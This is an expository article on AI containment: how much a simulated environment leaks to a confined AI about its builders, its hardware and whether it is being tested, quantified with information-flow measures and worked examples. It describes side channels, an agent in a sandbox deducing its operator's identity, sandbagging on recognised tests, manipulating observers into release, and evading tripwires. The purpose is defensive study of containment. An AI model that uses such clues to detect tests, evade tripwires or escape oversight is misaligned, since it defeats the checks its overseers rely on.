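# Measuring how much a virtual world reveals about the outside

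## What it means for a virtual world to leak

AI containment (also called AI boxing or AI confinement) is the practice of running an AI behind barriers that limit what it can do to the rest of the world and what it can learn about it. One such barrier is a virtual world, a simulated environment or filtered body of data that makes up everything the AI can observe. The outside is everything beyond the virtual world. The builders may want to hide much of it, including who they are, what machine the AI runs on, the date, the physics of the real universe, and whether the AI is being tested. A virtual world leaks when an AI can learn something about the outside from what it observes inside.

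A virtual world with its makers' names written on a wall leaks more than a world with one slightly odd clock. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measures the size of such leaks, usually in bits. Gaboardi and Stoughton, in *Quantitative Information Flow*, list cryptographic protocols, election protocols and side-channel attacks among its uses. The same mathematics applies to a virtual world, because the builders hold a secret and the AI observes something that may depend on it.

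### Why hide the outside

One reason is to keep tests valid. An AI that can tell a test from ordinary use can behave well during the test and differently afterwards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models are starting to show this situational awareness reliably in experiments, and research into whether it can be prevented is still at an early stage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs many such tests. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* singles out the danger of sandbagging, in which an AI that recognises a test deliberately underperforms to look less capable than it is.

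Another reason is security. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) lists reading matter that would help an AI escape its container, including personal information about the researchers, books on psychology, negotiation and cybersecurity, and manuals for the software and hardware it runs on. A somewhat more capable system could learn psychology from novels and learn about its surroundings from physics texts. A system that can run experiments might not need documents at all. Deciding which facts to treat as sensitive is therefore a problem in itself.

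Hiding information from an AI can also stop it from looking up the answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, AI agents play games. The early test set-ups for *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) exposed enough information for an agent to identify its game, search the web, or start a second copy to practise on without being scored. The later set-up keeps the game's identifier out of every file, setting and program response the agent can see.

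Security engineers usually distrust "security through obscurity", meaning a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance. Babcock and colleagues think it is better suited to containment than to ordinary deployed systems, because researchers control all the information from which the contained AI learns, while the owner of a deployed system can't control what an attacker reads. Their argument is strongest for an AI that learns everything inside the virtual world, and weaker for a language model, which has usually learned from a vast amount of human text before it is contained. Hiding information also conflicts with some safety proposals, which require an AI to learn what humans value. Information about human preferences is also information about how to manipulate humans.

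### The leakproof world

Computer scientists have studied confinement for half a century, but mostly to keep information from getting out. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. For instance, a tax program that handles a customer's accounts should not pass them on to its author. Recent work on AI often has the same focus. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, define the residual risk of a sandbox as whatever crosses its boundary outward despite the controls. A virtual world that hides its makers, by contrast, leaks when information about the outside reaches the program confined inside it.

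Information leaking out of a virtual world is connected to information leaking in, as the philosopher David Chalmers explained in *The Singularity* (2010). He proposed a "leakproof singularity", in which people would first create human-level and more advanced AI in simulated worlds where nothing done inside can affect the outside. He then argued that a perfect version is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI that people cannot observe is of no use to them, and observing it lets information out. A vastly superhuman AI that understood human psychology could use its behaviour to persuade its observers to release it. So anyone who wants to stop the AI from getting out must also stop information about humans from getting in. That means not talking to the AI, giving it no human texts, and designing its world with as few quirks as possible, since the AI could use them to infer things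 about the designer.

Chalmers considered the full ideal unattainable against a superintelligence but worth approximating with earlier systems. In a later reply to critics, Chalmers added that simulations nobody watches would pose little danger of leakage, and that observed ones would pose the most. Leaving a simulation unwatched limits only the outward flow of information, since the world can still be full of clues about its makers.

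Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, set out to formalise the problem and proposed a more secure confinement protocol that might delay harm while people benefit from the system. The slides for a talk on *The AGI Containment Problem* credit Yampolskiy with the strictest output policy, which is to ask the AI a small number of multiple-choice questions, leaving too few bits of output for hidden messages or tricks. Counting the bits that go in is also possible, but it is harder because a questionnaire has a fixed number of possible answers, while a virtual world presents an AI with an enormous number of observations, most of which the builders did not intend as messages.

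### Three levels of containment

Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures into light, medium and heavy, largely by how much they burden the developers. Light measures are inexpensive and convenient enough for researchers who do not expect to build anything dangerous. Medium measures add burdens that a responsible team would accept even in a competitive race. For heavy measures, there is strong theoretical reason to believe that even a superintelligence could not circumvent them. Limiting what a virtual world reveals about the outside is a quite different task at each level.

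In light containment, the researchers avoid giving the AI sensitive material, perhaps with the help of an automatic content filter. Someone may still accidentally supply a sensitive item contained in a large dataset.

With medium containment, the AI interacts only with a virtual environment or some other computationally well-defined domain. The domain contains as few clues to the outside as possible, to keep the AI from deducing that it is a particular piece of software running in a larger world. Babcock and colleagues remark that DeepMind's Atari-playing program arguably already worked under these conditions.

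Heavy containment requires developers to place all of the AI's computations inside the virtual world, not just its actions, rewards and sensory input. They must then prove that a full description of the virtual world does not contain enough information to deduce anything significant about the outside. The computations must be inside because the description would otherwise omit them. In an ordinary video-game experiment, for example, the agent's program runs beside the game, so even a complete description of the game leaves out the agent's code and the processor that executes it. Basing the proof on a full description also means that developers don't have to guess how perceptive the AI is. However clever it is, it cannot extract more information about the outside from its observations than the full description contains.

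Babcock and colleagues concede that such guarantees "may not be tractable", and describe heavy containment as mathematically challenging. Part of the difficulty is the wording of the goal. "Enough information" requires a way to measure information, and "anything significant" requires a way to say which facts matter and how much an AI could do with a partial clue to one of them. People who have thought about this disagree widely on how much a capable mind can infer from a few bits. The medium level also requires a way to measure information, since a developer who promises "as few clues as possible" cannot compare two designs without some measure of a clue.

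### How information gets in

A virtual world leaks most plainly through content that refers to the outside, such as names, dates, texts and pictures. AISI researchers found how hard it is to remove all such content when they put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on their own research platform and told it to learn what it could about its deployment. The agent identified the organisation by name, inferred an operator's full name, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, mostly from network settings, certificates and lists of files and models that nobody had thought of as informative. The researchers hardened the sandbox after each round, and the agent repeatedly found another way to the same facts. The sandbox was a working computing environment with tools, not a world built from the ground up to hide its makers, so we can infer little from it about the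 best that builders could achieve. But the test does show that builders can't reliably judge how many clues an environment contains from the ones they already know about.

Information also enters through design choices. A 24-hour day and decimal numerals on signposts can hint at the world a simulated planet's builders come from, even if nothing in the simulation mentions Earth. AISI warns that stripping an environment of detail may not hide the fact that it is a test, since the lack of detail can also be a signal.

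A virtual world can also leak through timing and hardware behaviour, which are less visible. Stephen Chong, a computer scientist at Harvard, summarises Lampson's distinction between legitimate channels, such as files and network messages, and covert channels, such as execution time, heat, noise and power consumption. Chong calls a covert channel a side channel when an adversary only watches it and nobody cooperates at the other end. An AI inside a virtual world is in the position of that adversary. The slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* note that access to a clock "can reveal a surprising amount", but a clock is not always necessary. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) identified the type of graphics processor behind a language model solely from the model's inputs and outputs, because different processors and compilers leave slightly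 different traces in its computations. With access to the model's internals, they could tell processors apart with 83.9% to 100% accuracy.

A virtual machine that imitates a standard machine may still reveal the real one underneath. *Compatibility is Not Transparency*, by Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues, surveyed the anomalies that distinguish virtual hardware from real hardware and concluded that perfectly imitating a real machine in software is fundamentally infeasible. But the adversary in that paper knows how real machines behave. An AI that has never encountered another machine can't compare its own with anything, so it may notice an irregularity without being able to say what kind of processor causes it.

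The forum post *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* is more hopeful. It argues that once the builders remove the sources of nondeterminism, only random hardware errors remain, and that random bits are useless for breaking out. Removing nondeterminism is a sound engineering aim, because if a simulation produces exactly the same observations on every machine, an AI inside cannot use them to tell the machines apart. The claim about random errors needs more care. Individual errors may be random while their frequency depends on the type of hardware, in which case an AI that counts them learns something about the hardware. Determinism also doesn't prevent leaks through the world's content or design, since a deterministic program can still display its makers' names.

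The last route is the AI's own code and what it learned before entering the world. The agent in AISI's experiment read its own configuration files and worked out how the institute routed and authenticated its requests. A trained model also retains information from its training, and a small clue can make much of it usable. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* gives this as a further benefit of concealing the benchmark's name, because an agent without the name has fewer cues for recognising or retrieving what it may have memorised about the games in training.

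### Secret, observation, channel and prior

Measuring a leak requires first choosing which facts about the outside to treat as secret. Together, these facts are the *secret*, written X, a variable with several possible values. If the only concern is whether the AI is taking a test, X has two values. If the builders also want to hide the hardware, X has a separate value for each combination of test status and hardware. The *observation*, written Y, is what the AI, called the *observer*, sees in the virtual world.

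The *channel* is a table that connects the secret to what the observer sees. It has one row for each value of the secret and one column for each possible observation. The entry in row *x* and column *y* is the probability that the observer sees *y* when the secret is *x*, so each row adds up to 1. All four routes above, from a signpost to a processor's timing, enter the calculation in the same way, by changing the probabilities in the table.

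The *prior* is the list of probabilities that the observer gives to the values of the secret before it observes anything. Alvim, Mardziel and Hicks (2017), in *Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions*, describe a single list of this kind as the traditional representation of an adversary's knowledge, and point out that it can miss important structure. In the standard calculation the observer knows both the prior and the channel, and updates the prior by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each secret by the entry for that secret in the column it has observed, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

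p(x | y) = p(x) · p(y | x) / p(y)

Here p(y) is the overall probability of the observation, and the new list of probabilities is the *posterior*. Gaboardi and Stoughton present this as a guessing game in which the adversary starts with a prior on the private data and revises it after seeing the public output.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a list of probabilities leaves the observer. Shannon entropy, the most widely used version, is

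H(X) = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all values of the secret. Its unit is the *bit*, the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Four equally likely possibilities make 2 bits, eight make 3, and *n* make log₂ *n*. Uneven probabilities give less. An observer that is 90% sure it is in a test has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty left on the question, and one that is certain has none. The traditional definition of leakage follows directly: it is the reduction in uncertainty that the observation brings about. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, in *Belief in Information Flow*, object that an observer may start from false assumptions, so that a measure of uncertainty alone can miss whether its beliefs have become more accurate.

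The competing measures agree when leakage is zero. *Noninterference* is the condition that the observations do not depend on the secret, so every row of the table is the same. Each observation has the same probability under every value of the secret, so Bayes' rule leaves any prior unchanged. Clarkson and colleagues class noninterference as a qualitative property, meaning that a system either has it or lacks it.

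Whether a world meets even this strict condition depends on what one includes in the observation. Chong describes a program that loops forever whenever a secret number is greater than zero. Under a common definition, which compares only the results of runs that finish, the program satisfies noninterference. But anyone who waits long enough without getting a result has good reason to suspect that the number is positive. Likewise, a builder who leaves timing out of Y can prove that a virtual world leaks nothing even if the AI inside can learn the secret by timing events.

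### A running example

In one example, the builders of a virtual world want to hide which of four types of hardware runs the simulation and which of four operators is in charge of it. The secret is this pair of facts, which has 4 × 4 = 16 possible values. The observer considers all 16 values equally likely, so each has a prior probability of 1/16 and the prior entropy is log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

The world contains a clock whose behaviour depends on the processor running the world. A single reading of the clock indicates the true hardware type with probability 0.7 and each of the three wrong types with probability 0.1. These figures are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

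| True hardware | Clock indicates A | Clock indicates B | Clock indicates C | Clock indicates D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The complete channel has sixteen rows, one for each pair of hardware and operator. The operator has no effect on the clock, so each row above appears four times, once for each operator.

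## Choosing the secret and the observer's starting beliefs

How much a virtual world leaks depends on which facts about the outside count as the secret, and on how probable the observer considers each possibility beforehand. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) therefore defines leakage for a prior and a channel together. Many secrets have a fairly clear set of possible values, such as the password, social security number and current location that *Modeling secrets* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) starts with. The builders of a virtual world, however, have to list the possible outsides themselves.

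### One clock, three secrets

In the running example, the clock indicates the true hardware type with probability 0.7 and each wrong type with probability 0.1. It leaks nothing about the operator, because hardware and operator are unrelated in that example.

The result changes if the observer has some background knowledge. Suppose it knows that each of four organisations uses its own type of hardware, and that those with types A and B only test AI systems, while those with types C and D only put them to ordinary use. The observer considers the four organisations equally likely. It is also unsure which of two theories describes the physics outside, and considers them equally likely too. All four types of hardware are equally common under both theories.

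The test status affects the clock only through the hardware. To find the channel from test status to clock reading, one multiplies the probability of each hardware type given the test status by the probability of each reading given that hardware, then sums over the hardware types. In a test, the hardware is A or B with equal probability, so the clock indicates A with probability ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.4, and B with the same probability. A test therefore produces one of these two readings 80% of the time, compared with 20% for ordinary use. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) uses the term collateral leakage for what a channel reveals about a further, correlated secret.

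The table gives the *Shannon leakage*, also called mutual information, of a single reading. This is how much the reading reduces the entropy of the secret on average.

| Secret | Entropy before the reading | Shannon leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Which organisation runs the world | 2 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Whether this is a test | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Which theory of physics is true | 1 bit | 0 bits |

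A different observation could reverse the order. If objects in the virtual world follow the builders' own law of gravity, watching them fall may reveal a lot about physics and nothing about the organisation.

The leakage figure depends on the observer's prior as well as on the secret. An observer that is already 90% sure it is in a test gains only 0.10 bits on that question from the same clock, and an observer that is certain gains none. A low figure can therefore mean that the world reveals little or that the observer had little left to learn. This is one reason an AI's memory matters. An AI that remembers earlier runs starts the next one with a different prior, so a leakage figure calculated for the first run no longer applies. Babcock and colleagues include preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs among their medium containment measures.

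### The outside is a single fact

Assigning probabilities to the outside is somewhat artificial, because one particular organisation runs the virtual world on one particular machine, and nobody drew either at random. But if the builders enter only the actual outside in the channel table, the table has one row and the secret has zero entropy. The calculated leakage is then zero, even if the builders' names are visible throughout the virtual world. A probability model therefore needs alternatives, meaning outsides that could have been real but aren't.

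The list of alternatives also limits how large the leakage can be. With sixteen possible outsides, no virtual world can leak more than 4 bits, even one that contains a complete encyclopedia of the real world. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) describes a similar absurdity in biology. If we treat an animal as one of the about 2¹⁰⁰ life forms that exist at a given time, its DNA can hold at most 100 bits of information. The paper also quotes Andrey Kolmogorov, who thought that the probabilistic definition worked well for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but did not see how to apply it to a novel. A full description of the outside is more like the novel.

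### The prior of an ignorant observer

The builders can avoid this difficulty by using probabilities to describe the AI's ignorance. The outside is fixed, but the AI doesn't know what it is. The builders list the possible outsides an AI might consider and assign each the probability an uninformed AI would.

If every possibility gets equal probability, the results depend on how the builders divide up the possibilities. If the list contains one kind of test and one kind of ordinary use, the probability of a test is 50%. If somebody splits the test into nine kinds, that probability rises to 90%, and the clock's leakage about whether this is a test falls from 0.28 to 0.10 bits, even though the virtual world and what the AI has been told haven't changed.

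The theory of Kolmogorov complexity offers a less arbitrary prior. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a description x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. The *universal distribution* gives each description the weight

m(x) = 2^(−K(x))

so that each additional bit of program halves the weight. Grünwald and Vitányi call this a rigorous form of Occam's razor. For any prior that a computer can calculate, the universal distribution gives every description at least as much probability, apart from a constant factor. The guarantee is loose, however. If the shortest program for the other prior is 100 bits long, the factor can be about 2¹⁰⁰.

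The universal distribution might suit an AI that has learned nothing before it enters the virtual world. It poorly describes the starting beliefs of a language model trained on much of the internet, because that training gives the model strong expectations about who builds AI systems and why.

### Comparing descriptions by program length

*Algorithmic mutual information* needs neither a prior nor a list of alternatives. It compares two individual descriptions, in this case a description x of the outside and a description y of the virtual world. The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as input. The information in y about x is the number of bits that the input saves:

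I(y : x) = K(x) − K(x | y*)

Here y* is the shortest program that prints y. Up to a constant, I(y : x) also equals K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), so the world contains as much information about the outside as the outside does about the world.

For example, the builders may copy a file of 10,000 random bits from their office into the virtual world. A program that prints the description of the outside can then read the file from the world instead of containing it, which saves about 10,000 bits. If the shared file instead holds the first million binary digits of π, the saving is less than 30 bits plus a constant, because a short program can calculate the digits. This small saving seems right, since an AI could work out π without learning anything about its makers.

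Algorithmic mutual information fits the goal of heavy containment, which concerns what one can deduce from a full description of the virtual world. However, no program can calculate K(x) for every x. A file compressor gives an upper limit on complexity, but algorithmic mutual information is a difference between complexities, and upper limits on each of them do not limit the difference in either direction. For example, a compressor would detect no pattern in an encrypted copy of the builders' records. Yet a program that includes the 256-bit key can recover the records, so the algorithmic mutual information is nearly as large as the information in them. Algorithmic mutual information also ignores how long a program takes to run, so it can greatly exceed what a real AI could extract.

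Description complexity also works badly for small secrets, because it depends on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi show that switching languages changes the complexity by no more than a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This hardly matters for a description of millions of bits. But the answer to "Is this a test?", one of the secrets builders most want to keep, is a single bit. The constant is much larger than that, so the measure is useless for this secret.

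Using mutual information still requires choosing a secret. Kolmogorov observed that a map contains considerable information about a region, while the microstructure of its paper and ink has no relation to the microstructure of the ground. Someone has to decide whether the description of the outside covers only organisations and machines or goes down to the atoms. Even if the mutual information is large, the virtual world may not contain a readable message. *Information Distance* (2010) notes that two objects can have a lot of mutual information but very little common information, meaning a string that is easy to obtain from either object alone.

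The two approaches roughly agree on average. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that if a computable distribution generates the pairs of descriptions, the average algorithmic mutual information differs from the Shannon leakage by at most about twice the complexity of the distribution. We can use the algorithmic version to explain what it could mean for one actual world to contain information about one actual outside, but we still have to choose a prior to get a number.

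### Observers with mistaken beliefs

An AI's starting beliefs may also be wrong. Clarkson and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a password that is A, B or C. An attacker has heard from a usually reliable informant that it is A, and assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The attacker then tries A.

If the password is A, the attacker becomes certain of something they already thought very likely. If it is C, the login fails, and the attacker now gives B and C a 50% probability each. Intuitively, the attacker has learned much more in this case. But the entropy of the attacker's beliefs has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so a measure based on uncertainty gives a leakage of −0.84 bits.

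Clarkson and colleagues measure accuracy instead. If b(x) is the probability that the attacker gave to the true value before the observation, and b′(x) the probability afterwards, the flow of information is

Q = log₂ ( b′(x) / b(x) )

Confirming the correct belief conveys log₂(1/0.98), or 0.03 bits, while correcting the wrong one conveys log₂(0.5/0.01), or 5.64 bits. The second figure is larger than the 2 bits that are enough to store the password because the attacker's starting belief was so badly wrong. If the attacker tries B next and fails again, only C remains, and the second attempt adds exactly 1 bit.

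The same thing can happen in a virtual world. An AI that is 98% sure it is in ordinary use gains 5.64 bits if it discovers that it is in a test, even though the question has only two answers. A false belief may keep an AI ignorant for a while, but the leak is larger if the AI discovers the truth.

The flow can also be negative. Suppose the AI considers the four hardware types equally likely and the clock indicates a wrong one. The probability of the true type falls from 0.25 to 0.1, a flow of −1.32 bits. A correct reading raises it to 0.7, a flow of 1.49 bits. Correct readings occur 70% of the time, so the average is 0.64 bits, equal to the Shannon leakage. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone (2016), in *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information*, note that the belief-based measure reduces to the Shannon measure whenever the observer's belief matches the actual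 prior. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider (2009) found that a deterministic program cannot misinform an observer, because its output only rules out secrets that could not have produced it, and these never include the true secret. This result assumes that the observer knows how the program works, so a false signpost can still mislead an AI that doesn't know how its world was made.

An observer can start with a false belief that no output will correct. Hamadou and colleagues give the example of a secret number from 0 to 3 and a program that reveals only whether it is in the lower or the upper half. If the number is even, an observer convinced that it is odd will never find out, because each half contains an odd number. Similarly, an AI that gives zero probability to being in a virtual world cannot come to believe it is in one by Bayes' rule, whatever it sees. Clarkson and colleagues avoid such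 cases by requiring the observer to give every possibility at least a minimum probability.

The belief-based measure requires knowing both the truth about the outside and what the AI actually believes about it. The builders know the truth, but the AI's beliefs are harder to establish, especially if the AI has a reason to hide them.

### Leakage in a single run

Shannon leakage averages over everything the observer might see, which is useful when builders are deciding whether to start a virtual world. Once the world is running, they may want to know how much the AI has learned from what it has actually seen, so that they can stop the run if necessary.

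The obvious method is to compare the observer's entropy before and after an observation, but this can fail even when the observer's prior is reasonable. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) gives an example in which the secret is 00, 10 or 11, with probabilities of 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. A program outputs *a* if the secret is 00 and *b* otherwise. An observer who sees *b* learns that the first digit is 1, yet the entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, for an apparent leakage of −0.33 bits.

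They explain that the old method uses the prior both to guide what the observer does and to judge how well the observer does. After the output *b*, the prior still describes what the observer used to believe, but it is no longer a good standard for judging the observer, because 00 is now impossible.

The new measure separates choosing an action from judging it. Bob knows only the prior, while Alice has also seen the output. Each chooses the best action according to their own beliefs, but both actions are judged by Alice's beliefs. The leakage is the difference between their results. In the version that corresponds to Shannon entropy, each announces a list of probabilities and receives a penalty equal to the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the true secret. Bob's expected penalty is 4 bits and Alice's is 1 bit, so the run has leaked 3 bits.

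Unlike the belief-based measure, this one does not require knowing the true secret, because it uses the best available knowledge instead. The result is never negative for a single observation, and its average over all possible runs equals the usual leakage. In this example, the output *a* occurs seven times out of eight and leaks only 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54 bits.

The average leakage can be far smaller than the leakage in a single run. Suppose the operator is one of four equally likely candidates, and a fault displays the operator's name in one run out of a million. The average leakage is two millionths of a bit, but the AI in the run with the fault learns all 2 bits.

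A precaution that reduces leakage on average can also fail in a single run. In another example from Soares and colleagues, a health database contains the answer "no". A privacy program that reports the wrong answer a third of the time outputs "yes". The engineers add a second program, which turns "yes" into "no" half the time. On average, this noise can only reduce leakage, but in this run it turns "yes" back into "no", and an observer who would have guessed wrongly now guesses correctly. Likewise, adding noise to a virtual world's clock can reduce leakage on average and still increase it in a particular run.

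### Which facts to hide

None of these measures determines which facts belong in the secret. According to Babcock and colleagues, it is usually clear in cybersecurity which information is sensitive, but this is much less clear in AI containment, and safety researchers still have to work it out. Some candidates are specific to containment, such as the details of any tripwires the builders install to shut the AI down if it behaves suspiciously. An AI that knows those details could avoid triggering the tripwires. Even with a complete list, researchers would still need to work out how valuable each fact is to the AI, which a count of bits does not measure.

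Facts about people are the hardest to classify, because the facts an AI needs to learn human values also help it manipulate people. Babcock and colleagues see containment as a temporary tool for developing and testing AI systems with more durable safety properties, and value learning is one such property. Value-learning systems, which containment is meant to make safe to test, are therefore among those that most need the facts it would hide.

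Collateral leakage gives a way to calculate the minimum information an AI gains about one fact by learning another. Suppose a person is equally likely to care most about fairness or status, and the argument most likely to persuade them appeals to that value 90% of the time. An AI that learns for certain which value the person cares about most also gains 0.53 bits about how to persuade them. Redesigning the virtual world can't reduce this amount, because it follows from the correlation between the two facts.

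The builders have some choice about which preferences to reveal. Babcock and colleagues suggest that some subsets of preference data may be enough to develop value-learning techniques but not enough to enable manipulation. They do not identify any such subsets. They also expect that value learning will make hiding information less effective against manipulation, and that developers will therefore need other safeguards as well.

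## Average uncertainty and the chance of a correct guess

Once the builders of a virtual world have chosen a secret and a prior, they have to decide how to measure what the AI learns. Shannon leakage measures how much an observation reduces the AI's uncertainty on average, while min-entropy leakage measures how much it raises the chance that the AI's best guess is correct. The two measures can rank two worlds in opposite orders. Boreale and Pampaloni's *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a long-running debate about their merits.

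### Two definitions

Shannon leakage is the entropy of the secret before the observation minus the average entropy after it:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X | Y) = Σ p(y) H(X | Y = y)

The sum runs over all possible observations, and H(X | Y = y) is the entropy of the observer's posterior after it sees *y*. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), a computer science thesis, explains entropy through a game of yes/no questions, in which an attacker may ask whether the secret belongs to any set of values they choose. The entropy is a lower limit on the average number of questions they need. With sixteen equally likely values, they need four questions, because each well-chosen question rules out half of the remaining values. Shannon leakage is therefore roughly the number of questions the observation saves.

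An AI in a virtual world usually has nobody to answer such questions. It may have to settle on one belief about the outside and act on it. Geoffrey Smith, a computer scientist at Florida International University, proposed a measure for this situation. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, defines the *vulnerability* of a secret as the chance that an observer's best guess is correct. Before and after the observation, it is

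V(X) = max p(x)

V(X | Y) = Σ p(y) max p(x | y)

where each maximum is over the values of the secret. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which this chance rises:

min-entropy leakage = log₂ ( V(X | Y) / V(X) )

An observation that doubles the chance of a correct guess leaks 1 bit, and one that quadruples it leaks 2 bits. This measure is called min-entropy leakage, after *min-entropy*, which is −log₂ V(X), where V(X) is the chance of guessing X correctly in one try. Min-entropy equals Shannon entropy when all values are equally likely, but it can be far lower otherwise. Gaboardi and Stoughton give an example with ten possible secrets and a Shannon entropy of about 2.44 bits. The best guess succeeds half the time, whereas a min-entropy of 2.44 bits would mean a success rate of 2^(−2.44), or about 18%.

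### The clock reading in full

In the running example, the AI starts with 4 bits of entropy about the pair of hardware and operator, and its best guess has a 1/16 chance of being correct.

Suppose the clock indicates hardware A. The probability of A rises from 0.25 to 0.7, and the probability of each other type falls to 0.1. Since the clock reveals nothing about the operator, each of these probabilities divides equally among the four operators. The four pairs that include hardware A now have a probability of 0.175 each, and the other twelve have 0.025 each. The entropy that remains is

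4 × 0.175 × log₂(1/0.175) + 12 × 0.025 × log₂(1/0.025) = 1.76 + 1.60 = 3.36 bits

The other three readings give the same result, so 3.36 bits is also the average, and the Shannon leakage is 4 − 3.36 = 0.64 bits.

The AI's best guess is any one of the four pairs that each have a probability of 0.175. Its chance of being right has risen from 0.0625 to 0.175, a factor of 2.8, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂ 2.8 ≈ 1.49 bits.

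The AI would still guess the pair wrong more than four times out of five. If the builders only want to hide the hardware, the chance of a correct guess rises from 0.25 to 0.7. The increase is again a factor of 2.8, or 1.49 bits of leakage, but now the AI is usually right. Min-entropy leakage measures only the relative increase, so builders also need to look at the chance of a correct guess.

### Smith's two programs

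Smith argues against Shannon leakage mainly by comparing two programs that reveal something about the same secret. The secret is an 8*k*-bit number, with *k* at least 2, and all its possible values are equally likely.

- The *all-or-nothing program* outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8. Otherwise it outputs the number 1.
- The *last-bits program* always outputs the last *k* + 1 bits of the secret.

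Both programs are deterministic, so the Shannon leakage of each is simply the entropy of its output. The all-or-nothing program outputs 1 with probability 7/8. It outputs each of the 2^(8k−3) multiples of 8 with probability 2^(−8k). The entropy is

(7/8) × log₂(8/7) + 2^(8k−3) × 2^(−8k) × 8k = 0.169 + k

The last-bits program has 2^(k+1) equally likely outputs, so it leaks *k* + 1 bits. By this measure it is slightly worse than the all-or-nothing program.

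The two programs give an observer very different chances of guessing the whole secret. The all-or-nothing program reveals the whole secret an eighth of the time, and a guess may be right the rest of the time, so the overall chance is just over 1/8. The last-bits program leaves 7*k* − 1 bits unknown, so the chance is 1 in 2^(7k−1).

The table gives the results for *k* = 8, the size that *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) uses in its version of the example. The secret could be the 64-bit serial number of the machine that runs a virtual world.

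| | All-or-nothing program | Last-bits program |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the whole secret | just over 1/8 | about 1 in 36 quadrillion |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

Shannon entropy does put a limit on successful guessing, but the limit is weak. By *Fano's inequality*, an observer's chance of guessing wrongly is at least

(H(X | Y) − 1) / log₂(n − 1)

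where *n* is the number of possible secrets. For the 64-bit secret, this gives at least 0.86 for the all-or-nothing program, close to the true value of 0.875. For the last-bits program it gives at least 0.84, although a wrong guess is practically certain. No formula that uses only the remaining Shannon entropy and the number of secrets could do much better, because the all-or-nothing program comes so close to the limit.

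### Why the average comes before the logarithm

The definition of min-entropy leakage averages the chances of a correct guess over the observations and then takes a logarithm. The Shannon definition instead calculates the entropy after each observation and averages the results. *Quantitative Information Leakage*, a set of lecture slides, tries this second approach with min-entropy and rejects it because the leakage can be negative.

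Suppose an AI thinks there is a 50% chance that a famous laboratory operates its world, and it divides the other 50% equally among 1,024 lesser-known organisations. A sign in the world reveals only whether the operator is the famous laboratory. Before the AI reads the sign, its best guess is correct half the time, which is a min-entropy of 1 bit. Afterwards, it either knows the operator or has 1,024 equally likely candidates, so its average chance of guessing correctly is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/1,024, or about 0.5005. Converting this average to bits gives a min-entropy slightly below 1 bit and a leakage of about 0.0014 bits. If we instead average the min-entropies of the two outcomes, 0 and 10 bits, we get 5 bits and a leakage of 1 − 5 = −4 bits, even though the sign has made the AI's guesses slightly better.

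Averaging logarithms gives too much weight to cases in which the observer is unlikely to guess correctly. Chances of one in a thousand and one in a billion both add almost nothing to an average chance of success, but they are 10 bits and 30 bits on the logarithmic scale. *Fuzzy Extractors*, a cryptography paper about making keys from noisy data such as fingerprints, gives an example of how misleading this can be. An attacker sees a random string of 1,000 bits. The secret is identical to that string half the time, and otherwise it is an unrelated string of the same length. If we average the min-entropies, the secret seems to have 500 bits of security left, yet an attacker who guesses the string they saw is right slightly more than half the time. If we average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, slightly less than 1 bit remains. Cryptographers still use this second definition, and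 *Leakage-resilient Algebraic Manipulation Detection Codes with Optimal Parameters* (2025) says it is crucial that the average is inside the logarithm.

If we average the chance of a correct guess before taking the logarithm, min-entropy leakage is never negative, because an observer can always ignore what it has seen and make its original guess. Shannon entropy doesn't need this precaution because it is *concave*, meaning that a mixture of two lists of probabilities is at least as uncertain as the two lists are on average. Boreale and Pampaloni point out that min-entropy lacks this property. *Kolmogorov–Nagumo Mean Frameworks for Conditional Entropy* (Kamatsuka and Yoshida, 2026) gives a general rule for entropies defined by applying an increasing outer function to an inner function. If the inner function is concave and we average it before applying the outer function, an observation never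 increases the entropy on average. For min-entropy, the inner function is the negative of the chance of a correct guess, which is concave. Several other definitions of entropy after an observation are in use, so anyone who compares published figures should check which definition each one uses.

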